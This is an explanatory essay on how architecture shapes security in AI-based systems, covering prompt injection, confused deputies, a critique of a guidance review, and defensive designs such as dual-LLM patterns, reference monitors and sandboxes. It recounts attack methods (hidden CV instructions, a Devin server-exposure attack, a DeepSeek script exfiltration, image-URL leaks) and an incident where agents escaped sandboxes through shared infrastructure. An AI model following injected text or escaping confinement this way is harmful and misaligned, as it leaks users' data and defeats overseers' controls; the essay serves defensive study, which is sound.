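# Architectural design flaws and security failures in AI-based systems: the argument and the evidence

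## AI-based systems, their architecture, and what counts as a design flaw

An AI-based system is software that combines ordinary code with at least one AI component, a part that runs a trained model. This wording follows *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (2021), a survey by Martínez-Fernández and colleagues. The term covers both a photo album that tags faces and a coding assistant that edits files on its own. Attackers can get into these systems through mistakes in the code, as they can with any software. They can also exploit the way the parts fit together: what each part may read, what it may do, and where the system checks one part's requests to another. Some researchers argue that developers design these systems badly because they have too little advice on arranging the parts securely, and that attackers benefit.

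### The parts and how they connect

Take a product that helps recruiters sift job applications. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, describes the core of one: a language model receives an instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV itself. A working product needs more than that core. A fuller version might look like this:

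| Part | Its job in the recruiting product |
| --- | --- |
| User interface | The web page where a recruiter enters the requirements and reads the scores |
| Business logic | Ordinary code that fetches each CV, passes it to the model and acts on the score |
| AI component | The language model that scores the CV |
| Data store | The database of CVs, contact details and past scores |
| Tools | Functions that the model can call, such as sending an email or booking an interview |
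| Monitoring | Logs of what went into the model, what came out and which tools ran |

Most of the table is ordinary software. *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of Christian Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, makes the same point with a transcription service, whose speech model needs user accounts, storage, a payment service and monitoring to become a product. The chapter advises engineers to treat every model as an unreliable function that will sometimes return unexpected results, and to have other parts of the system compensate. In its example of a toaster whose model picks the toasting time, better training makes burnt toast rarer, but ruling out a kitchen fire takes a time limit in ordinary code or a thermal fuse. The analogy only partly applies to security. A toaster's errors happen by chance, but an attacker searches for inputs that cause errors, so a low error rate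 is less reassuring in a system that may be attacked.

The architecture of a system is its main parts, how they connect, and what each may do. A trust boundary is a line in the architecture where the system must check data or requests before letting them through. In the recruiting product, one runs between the CVs that strangers upload and everything behind the upload page. Least privilege is the principle that each part gets only the access its task needs, so a model that only scores CVs would have no way to send email.

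Architectural choices are hard to undo. *Thinking like a Software Architect*, another chapter of Kästner's book, describes how three friends wrote Twitter as a single program with a single database. When the site became popular, its developers added caches and bought more machines, but after 2010 they gave up on this approach and redesigned the whole system. Twitter's problems were speed and cost, but the chapter also lists security among the qualities that are very hard to fix in a finished system without a substantial rewrite.

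### One stream of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, predicts the next one, adds it to the end and repeats. The sequence has to contain everything the model is to work from at that moment: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any document or web page the system has fetched. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, explain how developers rank these sources. Markers label each stretch of the sequence as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. System instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the model follows the ranking only as far as it has been trained to.

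Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction. In David C's example, an applicant hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve the application. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the applicant has no direct access to the AI system.

Older software has a similar problem in SQL injection, where text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command. Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws*, a report from the IEEE Center for Secure Design, told designers to keep data and control instructions strictly apart for this reason. Developers can do this in databases with a "parameterised" query, which keeps the command separate from the data so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that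 a language model offers nothing equivalent, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice that creates no hard security boundary. If that is right, a designer who wants the separation has to build it outside the model.

### Agents, tools and borrowed authority

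A successful injection against a model that only returns a score corrupts that score, but an injection can do more harm when the model can use tools. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In rough outline, the model receives a task and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a request to use one. Ordinary code carries out the request and appends the result to the token stream. The model then continues from the longer stream, either with another request or with a final answer. Each pass can bring in outside text that can influence the next action.

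The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. Before it, every new data source needed its own custom connection. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes servers that expose data and clients, the AI applications, that connect to them. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers when it handed the standard to a fund under the Linux Foundation, according to *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). By July 2026, the main software kits were drawing close to half a billion downloads a month, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported when it released that month's version of the standard. Downloads overstate the number of systems because automated builds fetch the same kit repeatedly, but a design choice in such a widely used standard still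 affects many systems. The July version tightened the rules for how clients and servers identify each other, but any text a server returns can still end up in the model's input stream.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and two security organizations, points out that agents often need to pick up new instructions in the middle of a task, for instance from the descriptions that come with MCP tools. A designer therefore cannot simply forbid the model to act on anything it reads. The paper compares this to a web browser that loads new code while a page is open. The browser can identify the address the code came from and confine the code. With agents, the source of an instruction is hard to establish, and confinement within the model is at best probabilistic.

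An agent that follows injected instructions uses its own permissions on a stranger's behalf. This is called a confused deputy, a term much older than language models. It comes from Hardy's essay *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had used its own permission to write to a file the user chose, because it had no way to keep the two sources of authority separate.

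*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy condition for agents using a set R of permitted (party, resource) pairs. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it uses its own permission to access a resource for a user who lacks permission, so that (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee may not open the personnel database, but the agent may, for its administrative work. A plain request is enough to cause the failure, without any hidden text. Prompt injection can produce the same result, and David C proposes treating the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" whose mistakes designers should expect and contain.

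### Flaws and bugs

Hardy insists that the compiler's code for writing output was correct when it was written and "became wrong" on the day the company gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. This is a clear example of a design flaw, a weakness in the architecture that remains even if programmers code every part correctly. An implementation bug is a coding mistake that a programmer can fix without changing the design. Peterson (2006) concluded in *Bugs and flaws*, a message to a secure coding mailing list, that developers can and should fix a bug locally, whereas the remedy for a flaw may belong at a different level of the system.

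The recruiting product could easily have both a bug and a design flaw. Suppose recruiters should see only their own company's candidates, and every page that displays a CV is supposed to check this. On one page the programmer compares the wrong two numbers, so any recruiter with an account can open any CV. This is a bug, and correcting the line removes it. Suppose also that the model that reads strangers' CVs can search the whole candidate database and send email to any address. Every function works as specified, but an applicant could hide instructions in a CV and, if the model follows them, have the database mailed out. This is a design flaw. There is no faulty line to correct, so the fix is to take a permission away from the model or put a check between it and the mail function.

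Real cases are often harder to classify as bugs or design flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it let one network-diagnostic command run without approval, and an attacker could use that command to send secrets out. The fix is very local, since it only requires removing the command from the list of exemptions, and this makes the case look like a bug. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies it as a violation of design principles because the agent may not need uniform access to such commands with unrestricted arguments. Both readings are defensible, so any count of flaws and bugs depends on which reading the person counting prefers.

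Anyone counting design flaws must also decide what counts as one flaw. Tuma, Hosseini and colleagues (2019), in *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws*, compiled a catalogue of 19 flaws by grouping entries from public lists of software weaknesses that the same design problem could cause. For example, they merged three entries into "missing authentication". Three master's and three doctoral students then used the catalogue and its checklists to inspect the design documents of a home-monitoring system. On average, the students found about half of the 48 flaws the researchers had identified, and very few of their reports were wrong. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people reviewing a design on paper miss many flaws even when they know what to look for.

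### From a weakness to a failure

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. Not every design flaw is a vulnerability. If the recruiting firm's own staff wrote every document that the model reads, its excessive permissions would still be a flaw, but an outsider would have no obvious way to exploit them. Tuma and colleagues note that analysing threats takes more thought than answering closed questions about a design, because analysts accept a finding only once they have a realistic attack scenario.

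In a demonstrated attack, someone, usually a researcher, has successfully exploited the weakness in a test. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. This rate depends heavily on who is attacking. Ye and colleagues cite work in which skilled humans and adaptive attacks approached a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect scores on standard injection tests.

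A security failure is an event in which an attacker exploits a vulnerability and causes harm. The attacker can be an AI agent as well as a person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which AI agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

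The argument about missing guidance connects these stages in a chain: missing guidance, flawed design, vulnerability, security failure. Guidance here means concrete architectural advice on how to arrange and connect a system's parts securely. *Designing Secure AI-based Systems* (Schneider, Saha and colleagues, 2024), a literature review, found little such guidance and says that the lack "can in turn lead to architectural security issues". In the recruiting product, the team would find no advice on connecting a model to a mail function and would connect the two directly. That would create a vulnerability, which an applicant would eventually exploit.

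Any link between guidance, design flaws and break-ins can fail. A team may never read good advice, or may read it and ship a flawed product anyway. Another safeguard may keep attackers away from a bad design, and a vulnerability can go unused for years. A break-in may have started with a stolen password and have nothing to do with the design. Failing to find guidance is therefore not evidence of break-ins, and a break-in is weak evidence of what the developers had read.

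Other explanations compete with this one. One is that the weakness lies in the model, which does not reliably separate instructions from data, whatever system surrounds it. Another is that the failures come from ordinary coding errors and careless deployment, which are just as much a problem in software without AI. A third is that developers lack incentives to choose the safer design. They may know it but skip it to release a first product sooner, and managers have little basis for rewarding those who don't. This is because, as the security specialist Jim DelGrosso observes in IEEE's *Q&A with Jim DelGrosso*, fixing bugs lowers a bug count, but there is no "flaw count" for good design to lower.

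## The case that missing guidance leads to insecure designs

Schneider and colleagues open their literature review by saying that engineers can find plenty of free advice on using established security technologies, but much less on connecting an AI component securely to the rest of a system. They write that recommendations and design patterns for AI-based systems are "not yet available to the same extent as for other types of systems". The argument is that some teams that have to work without such advice will produce insecure designs.

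### Earlier complaints

Researchers had complained for years about the lack of advice by the time Schneider and colleagues presented their review in October 2024. Muccini and Vaidhyanathan (2021), in *Software Architecture for ML-based Systems*, describe a project that cut waiting times at the Uffizi Gallery in Florence from hours to minutes, using a ticketing system that predicted visitor flows with machine learning. They blame much of the difficulty of designing the system on the fact that "there were no standard practices to be followed", and they call for new ways to describe, plan and update the architecture of systems that learn from data. The only security problem they describe from the project is that an attacker who overloaded the system could stop it from releasing tickets while the museum was half empty. They report no such attack, and security advice is only a small part of the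 architectural advice they found lacking.

*Software architecture challenges for ML systems*, by Lewis, Ozkaya and Xu, made a related point in the same year. According to Schneider and colleagues, it listed architecture practices and patterns as an open problem whose solution would improve both security and adoption. The Software Engineering Institute (2021) at Carnegie Mellon University, where Lewis and Ozkaya worked, told audiences that systems with AI components need early and continuous architectural work. These are the judgements of experienced architects, who did not measure how much advice existed or what developers did without it.

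Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) looked more directly at what developers do in *Architecture Decisions in AI-based Systems Development*. They searched the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 32 AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and kept 174 posts and 128 project discussions that dealt with architecture decisions. These contained 137 mentions of a quality that developers wanted from the system. Performance accounted for 37.2% of them, maintainability for 13.9%, and security for 4.4%, or six mentions. The one security mention they print as an example is about keeping a model on a server so that users cannot copy it, not about what the model itself may do.

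Developers who had never read about secure design would probably not bring it up, so the low figure fits the argument. But the figure would also be low if developers knew about the risks but cared more about speed, or if their applications faced few risks. Games made up 31% of the application domains in the sample and chatbots 2%, and a computer opponent in a game seldom handles valuable data. The discussions also predate the rush to build products on language models that began in late 2022.

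### 1,161 articles and 42 publications

Schneider and colleagues set out to collect whatever advice existed in academic work and grey literature, which here meant publications by agencies, industry groups and similar organizations.

The search of academic literature covered four databases. The query combined a term for the kind of system, such as "AI based" or "AI component", with a term for advice, such as "guideline", "best practices", "rule" or "antipattern" (a common design that causes trouble). It returned 1,161 articles, excluding duplicates. To be included, an article had to present architectural guidelines for AI-based systems. The search excluded articles more than ten years old, articles about a single industry or use case, and articles about models rather than the systems around them.

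Two authors judged every article independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two authors' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.70 on titles and abstracts, 0.81 on introductions and conclusions, and 1.0 on full texts. The scores show that they applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still have been too narrow.

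Three articles remained. Lu and colleagues compiled a catalogue of patterns for responsible AI, Bogner and colleagues surveyed antipatterns and technical debt (shortcuts that make software harder to change later), and Shahriar and colleagues surveyed privacy risks. All three are secondary studies, which summarize other people's research, and none is mainly about security. Schneider and colleagues suspect that they found only summaries because they looked for general advice, while most of the original research describes single cases. They conclude that the literature is still at an early stage.

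For the grey literature, the review team listed 20 organizations that developers are likely to consult. Six security researchers, three of them on the team, named 17, and the rest came from a web search. Two team members then went through everything the organizations had published and picked out 42 items on AI whose title and description suggested architectural content. Ten came from the American research organization MITRE, and seven each from the EU's cybersecurity agency and its German counterpart. Twelve of the 20 organizations had none. After reading the 42 items closely, the two team members rejected them all because none contained guidelines or any other architectural information for AI-based systems.

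The best support for the comparison with other kinds of software is an earlier study by some of the same researchers. It extracted architectural security rules for microservice applications, which are built out of many small services, from organizations' publications. The same approach found no such rules for AI. However, microservices had been in wide use for years when the earlier study was done, so the difference may be due more to how long advice takes to appear than to anything peculiar to AI.

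### The sixteen guidelines

From the three surviving articles, Schneider and colleagues distilled 16 guidelines and noted the reasons that the articles gave for each.

| Guideline | Reasons given |
| --- | --- |
| Let users switch the AI component between acting automatically and making suggestions for review | Safety, security |
| Combine several different AI components to reach a decision | Ethics, performance, reliability |
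| Run identical AI components in parallel | Ethics, reliability, security |
| Record outputs and related system information in a "black box" | Ethics, explainability, responsible AI |
| Check outputs continuously against ethical requirements | Ethics |
| Compare the outputs of redundant AI components | Accountability, safety, security |
| Adapt existing design methods, such as standard diagrams | Ethics, responsible AI |
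| Offer the system over a network interface instead of letting users run their own copy | Responsible AI, security |
| Keep a machine-readable register of all components | Ethics, responsible AI, security |
| Build reusable components with clear boundaries | Maintainability |
| Avoid incompatible data types | None |
| Use a single programming language where possible | Maintainability, security |
| Identify every consumer of the AI component's outputs and control access to them | Security |
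| Monitor the accuracy of predictions | Maintainability |
| Provide enough computing power and memory | Performance |
| Store data collected for retraining securely | Compliance, privacy, security |

Under the first guideline, the recruiting product described earlier would have a switch with two settings, automatic and review. On automatic, the product would reject or invite a candidate as soon as the model produced a score. On review, the score would be a suggestion, and nothing would happen until a recruiter approved it. A firm that suspected an attack could switch to review at once, without taking the product offline.

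The guideline on consumers covers programs that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. Suppose a colleague at the recruiting firm writes a script that reads scores from the logs and sends rejections to everyone below a threshold. The maintainers don't know about the script, so they can't tell that a corrupted score now has consequences outside the product. If the outputs were under access control, the colleague would have to ask for access first.

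Schneider and colleagues call all 16 of their guidelines "architectural security guidelines", but their table lists security as a reason for only eight, and as the only reason for just one, the one on consumers. Neither their search query nor their criteria for keeping an article mentioned security, so advice on any aspect of architecture could be included. They argue that some of the other guidelines probably help security too, since developers can better prevent security problems when they can keep an overview of a system with clear boundaries. That is plausible for clear boundaries, but much less so for checking outputs against ethical requirements.

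A team could follow nearly all of the 16 guidelines and still ship the design flaw in the recruiting product, whose model can both search the candidate database and send email. The guidelines don't include removing either permission from the model. The review switch would let a recruiter stop a suspicious email, but only while it was set to review. Running identical models in parallel would probably achieve little, because every copy would read the same CV and could follow the same hidden instruction.

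Schneider and colleagues also mapped the guidelines onto eight typical components of an AI-based system, adapted from Kästner's textbook. Six of the eight had at least one guideline, which they describe as high coverage, but most of the six had only one, and a component counted as covered whatever the reason behind the guideline. The other two, the user interface and the business logic, had no guidelines of their own, although each had one about its connection to the AI component. The gap in business logic surprised the researchers, who had expected advice on handling a model's outputs securely and coping with their unpredictability. Business logic is one of the main places where a designer could put a check that does not depend on the model.

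### From missing advice to insecure systems

Schneider and colleagues report that none of the 42 grey literature publications qualified. They call this worrying, because developers respect and often consult the organizations behind these publications, and they take it as a sign that developers lack guidance. They end this account with the causal claim quoted earlier, that missing guidance "can in turn lead to" security issues.

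The study claims only that missing guidance can lead to insecure designs, and it does not test even that claim. It did not interview developers, inspect systems, or count vulnerabilities or break-ins. Its evidence is about published work, and it recommends a large survey of practitioners as a next step.

Missing published guidance implies that developers lack the knowledge only if they depend on the kinds of publication the review searched and don't get the same advice elsewhere. The list of 20 includes none of the companies that sell AI models, but a developer who connects a model to a mail function will probably use the supplier's manual. Developers can also learn from courses and textbooks, one of which supplied the review's model architecture.

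Even published advice may go unused. *Design Patterns for AI-based Systems* (Heiland, Hauser and Bogner, 2023) cites a survey by Washizaki and colleagues in which 31% of machine learning practitioners solved design problems ad hoc, without consciously using existing patterns. Some may not have known that the patterns existed, in which case better guidance might have helped, while others may have been in a hurry. The survey covered design in general, so it does not show how many systems were less secure as a result. Finding out would require comparing designs made with and without security advice.

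### Advice that the review missed

The query contained neither "machine learning" nor "language model". Many researchers who write about the architecture of AI-based systems use "machine learning" or "ML" and may never write "AI-based". *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges* (Serban and Visser, 2021) compiles twenty architectural tactics for systems with "ML components", and *Architecting ML-enabled systems* (Nazir, Bucaioni and Pelliccione) collects best practices and design decisions. Neither work is mainly about security, and Serban and Visser found that even privacy played a marginal part in architects' decisions compared with traditional concerns such as scalability. The three articles that the review accepted were not mainly about security either.

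The omission of Heiland and colleagues' review is more telling, because the review has "AI-based Systems" in its title. The query included "antipattern" but not "pattern", and the review's title and abstract contain none of the query's other terms for advice. Heiland and colleagues reviewed academic and grey literature and extracted 70 design patterns from 51 sources. They classed 25 as architecture and nine as security and safety.

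One of the nine security and safety patterns puts a model inside rule-based safeguards, so that ordinary code with fixed rules determines how each prediction is used, as with the time limit in Kästner's toaster. In the recruiting product, a rule might allow the model to propose an email but reject any address that does not belong to a candidate or a recruiter. An architecture pattern in the same collection separates business logic from the model through a defined interface. Both patterns apply directly to the business logic for which Schneider and colleagues found no guideline.

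Heiland and colleagues also got a very different result from grey literature. They ran general web searches instead of checking a list of organizations, and 37 of their 70 patterns came only from non-academic sources such as books, web pages and white papers. But they found only one source for 42 of the patterns, and their security and safety group includes a scheme for issuing ethics credentials, so the group's label is as loose as the one on the 16 guidelines. Still, the collection shows that someone who searched differently could find relevant advice in early 2023.

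Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that bias may have affected every step they did by hand, and that they might have found only three articles because their exclusion criteria were too strict. They think a lack of research is the more likely explanation, and defend the criteria as necessary to remove a lot of irrelevant work. They also concede that the architecture they used for the mapping is based on one expert's experience and may not be general. They do not discuss whether the wording of their query limited the results, but the patterns they missed suggest that it did.

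The most serious omission is in the grey literature. One of the 20 organizations was the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common security risks are familiar to many web developers. None of its publications passed the first screening, although OWASP (2023) had probably published its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* by then. Version 1.1 of that list came out on 16 October 2023. Schneider and colleagues do not date their search, but they released their data in May 2024. They may have passed over the list because its title suggests a ranking of vulnerabilities rather than design advice.

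OWASP's guidance contains a good deal of design advice. It told developers to put trust boundaries between the language model, external sources and any tools, and to treat the model as an untrusted user. It also told them to give the model only the access its task requires, and to have the system that receives a request decide whether to allow it, rather than leaving that to the model. The OWASP (2023) slides for version 1.0 already recommended trust boundaries, limited privileges and human approval.

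One of OWASP's examples resembles the flaw in the recruiting product. An assistant summarizes a person's incoming email through a plugin that can also send messages, and a hidden instruction in one email causes the assistant to send spam from that person's account. OWASP gives three ways to prevent this: using a plugin that can only read mail, connecting to the mailbox with read-only access, or requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. This is concrete architectural advice, and it would have met the review's requirement that a statement clearly describe a desired or undesired property of the system.

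The second publication to check is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from many other countries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), one of the partners, dates it to 27 November 2023. Schneider and colleagues read and rejected two NCSC publications among their 42, but they report only how many came from each organization, so it is unclear whether this was one of them.

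The joint guidelines' chapter on secure design says that if an AI component needs to trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to other systems, the developer should apply "appropriate restrictions" to what it can do, with fail-safes outside the AI where necessary. It also says developers should limit access according to least privilege, isolate third-party models and treat them as untrusted code. The chapter does not specify which restrictions are appropriate or where in the system to enforce them. A reader could fairly call that too vague to build from, but it is no vaguer than the advice to provide enough computing power and memory, which did make it into the 16.

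The criteria may have contributed to the rejections. Schneider and colleagues say they applied the same criteria to the organizations' publications as to the academic articles, and one of these excluded anything that had not appeared in a conference, a journal or a book. Read literally, that would rule out almost everything an agency publishes. But they attribute the rejections to the absence of architectural content, so it is unclear whether this criterion had any effect.

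OWASP's list is evidence against the claim that no organization offered usable advice, but its introduction supports a version of the argument for the period before the list. OWASP wrote that developers unfamiliar with the risks of language models had been left with "scattered resources", and that teams were adopting the models faster than anyone could establish thorough security practices, leaving many applications vulnerable. It again gave no data to show that the applications were vulnerable. Fast adoption also fits the rival explanation that developers skip the safer design to release sooner. The NCSC similarly warned that security often becomes a secondary consideration when development moves fast.

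Whether missing guidance can explain an insecure system therefore depends on when the system was built. A team that connected a language model to a mailbox in early 2023 would have had to piece together security advice from research papers, blog posts and general principles such as least privilege. By the end of that year, it could read OWASP's mailbox example and the remedies for free. If a team repeated the mistake in that example in 2024, either the advice never reached its developers or they did not act on it. Organizations have published much more since mid-2024, and OWASP's list has reached a 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

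## The case that design decisions create the weakness

Anyone who connects a language model to a mailbox has to decide what the model may read, what it may do and which code checks its requests. On the architectural view, these decisions largely determine what an attacker can achieve. If a model follows the same hidden instruction in two products, it may produce a wrong score in one but let the attacker steal a database in the other.

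*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this view furthest, arguing that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* by comparing agents with operating systems. The language model corresponds to a computer's user. The agent's runtime, the ordinary code that runs the loop, corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to files and devices. A kernel has to protect the system even when a user falls for a phishing email, and Pirch and colleagues want runtimes to do the same when a model follows an injected instruction.

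Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight of the principles behind this position in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) urges developers to apply them to agents. They include least privilege; complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object; and separation of privilege, which makes a sensitive action depend on two independent conditions, like a safe-deposit box that needs two keys. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adapts separation of privilege to agents by forbidding combinations of capabilities that are dangerous together.

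Suppose the recruiting product has grown into an assistant that reads CVs, queries staff records to find a suitable interviewer, and sends email. One applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to look up staff salaries and email them to the applicant.

### What the model reads

The simplest design puts all text, trusted and untrusted, into one token stream. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source assistants, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and all four did this.

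The arrangement is useful to developers because the model can use anything it has just read to decide what to do next. But the applicant's hidden line is also in the stream when the model picks its next tool. Operating systems avoid the equivalent problem by giving each running program its own memory. Programs that a user chains together exchange data only through explicit channels.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) offers six alternative designs, which all aim to prevent untrusted text from triggering any harmful action once an agent has taken it in.

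| Pattern | How it works | What hidden text can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Corrupt the value for its own document |
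| Dual LLM | A privileged model has the tools but never sees outside text, which a quarantined model without tools reads | Corrupt whatever the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models, and the program handles the outside text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request from the stream before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps that come before the deletion |

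Making the assistant plan before it reads the CV would stop the hidden line from adding a salary lookup. But if the recruiter has asked the assistant to find an interviewer in the staff records and write to the applicant, the plan already includes a lookup and an email. The CV could then influence what the assistant looks up and what it writes.

The dual LLM pattern, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison, can be stricter. The quarantined model returns a sealed value, such as an email address found in a document. The privileged model can pass this value to a tool without seeing it, and ordinary code fills it in when the tool runs. The privileged model never receives the text of a CV, so the wording cannot influence it. *Twin Agent* (2026) writes this arrangement as a function in which the privileged model's next action depends on trusted information, with the empty set in place of untrusted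 information.

Such designs make an agent less flexible. *Twin Agent* warns that planning everything in advance works poorly for long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep inspecting results and revising its approach.

### Access, authority and rules

An agent typically has the same access to every tool whether or not its current task needs it, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). A developer who gives the recruitment assistant one account with broad rights doesn't have to predict what each request will require. Those needs are also harder to predict than in older software, because a language model can perform the functions of almost any program, whereas a photo app has a narrow purpose and a phone can restrict it to photos.

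Broad access also helps attackers. According to David C, an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Devin, a coding agent with a tool for making a test server reachable from the internet. Devin visited a web page with hidden instructions, started a server that exposed its entire file system, used the tool to make the server public and sent the address to the attacker. A coding agent may well need that tool for testing, but it is unlikely to need it while reading an untrusted web page.

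One remedy is to enable only the tools the task needs and give the agent only the permissions of the person using it. This would prevent the confused-deputy failure in the earlier salary example. It does not stop the hidden line in the CV if the recruiter is allowed to query staff records, because the agent can then follow the applicant's instruction using the recruiter's permissions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same gap in a booking assistant that has only its user's calendar rights, since other people can plant instructions in the events they create. Permissions therefore have to depend on who wrote the text the agent reads as well as who made the request.

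The firm also has to decide where to put its rules. A developer can write a rule such as "keep staff data inside the company" in the prompt or enforce it in code. A sentence in the prompt takes a minute to write and covers cases that nobody has listed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that formal policy languages cannot capture words such as "sensitive" or "harmful", whose meaning depends on context. But only the model applies a rule in the prompt, so text that arrives later, such as the CV, can override it.

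The alternative is a reference monitor, ordinary code that receives every tool request and refuses whatever the policy forbids. A rule that only limits mail to recruiters and applicants would not stop the hidden line from leaking the salaries, because it sends them to an applicant. The monitor would also have to track what the assistant has read and block outside mail once staff records are in the token stream. This rule would also block a legitimate invitation that names the interviewer, unless ordinary code drafted the invitation from a template.

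Tightening an enforced rule has more predictable effects than adding to a prompt. When a designer removes a permission, a correctly working monitor still blocks everything it blocked before, whereas an extra sentence in a prompt may change the model's behaviour in unrelated cases.

Complete mediation is the difficult part, because a check on the mail function achieves little if the assistant can also run shell commands that send data. The firm's rule is about staff data, but the monitor can check only file names, addresses and strings of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch the semantic gap. Someone also has to write the policy, and if a language model does, nobody can prove that the policy matches what the firm meant.

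Some developers instead have a second language model judge each request. This makes attacks harder, but an attacker can craft text that gets past both models. Other developers have a person review requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that even a vigilant reviewer can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

### Output and running code

Many products pass a model's output straight to another program that acts on it. Often this is the product's purpose. A data-analysis assistant, for example, writes database queries and runs them, and a chat window turns the model's text into links, tables and images. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could exploit this in the chat service of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker hides an encoded script in a text file. When the victim's account processes the file,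 the model decodes the script, and the victim's browser runs it and sends the attacker a token that gives control of the account.

This required no mail function, only a browser that ran the model's output. The recruitment assistant could leak data in a similar way, even without its mail tool. If the recruiter's page displays any image that the model's answer links to, a hidden line could make the model put staff data in an image's address. The browser would then send the data out when it tried to fetch the image.

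A safer design treats the model's output as untrusted input. The page can show it as plain text, and the database can accept only prewritten queries with blanks for the model to fill in. These queries can answer only the questions that someone foresaw. Sanitizing free text keeps more of the product's usefulness, but the right method depends on where the text will appear. Text that is harmless in a document viewer may contain commands that a terminal would execute or a script that a browser would run.

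Agents that run code need confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. Without confinement, the program may reach the files, passwords and network connection of whoever runs the agent. Developers may leave confinement out because that access is convenient, or because the confinement doesn't work on every operating system. Nanobot's sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, works only on Linux, so its developers switched it off by default.

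IronClaw runs many of its tools in a sandbox that can access only a workspace folder and listed web addresses, while NemoClaw runs an entire agent in a sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that sandboxing a database agent's code does not make the agent less useful, although the agent can still leak data through the charts and answers it is designed to produce.

A sandbox also has to cover indirect routes. In the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, the agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted connections, but they shared a service that supplied software packages. The service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, and all the agents could write to its storage. They used the service to reach the internet and to communicate between sandboxes.

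*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the breach partly to a lack of complete mediation. The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a gap in any sandbox. The breach is compatible with both views, because defenders of principles such as complete mediation can say after any breach that someone applied them incompletely.

### Memory and teams of agents

OpenClaw and similar agents keep notes in text files and reload them later so that they don't have to relearn a user's preferences in every session. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out that any program or add-on can edit these files and that the agent treats their contents as authoritative, including notes added by an attacker. An injection can therefore outlast the conversation in which it arrived. If a hidden line in a CV made the assistant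 note that the applicant had already passed screening, the note would remain after someone deleted the CV.

Agents also condense their notes and history to save space. Pirch and colleagues call this a sensitive operation because it can make an error or an injected instruction permanent. When the model merges text from an outside source into a summary, the summary may also no longer show where that text came from.

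A safer system would record the source of each note, let only the runtime write to memory and keep a separate store for each user. Recording sources leads to label explosion. When a model combines several texts, developers have no reliable way to tell which ones shaped the output, so the system has to give the output every text's labels. Eventually every note carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish one note from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring each source's influence, for instance by removing it and seeing whether the agent's actions change, but lists this as an open research problem.

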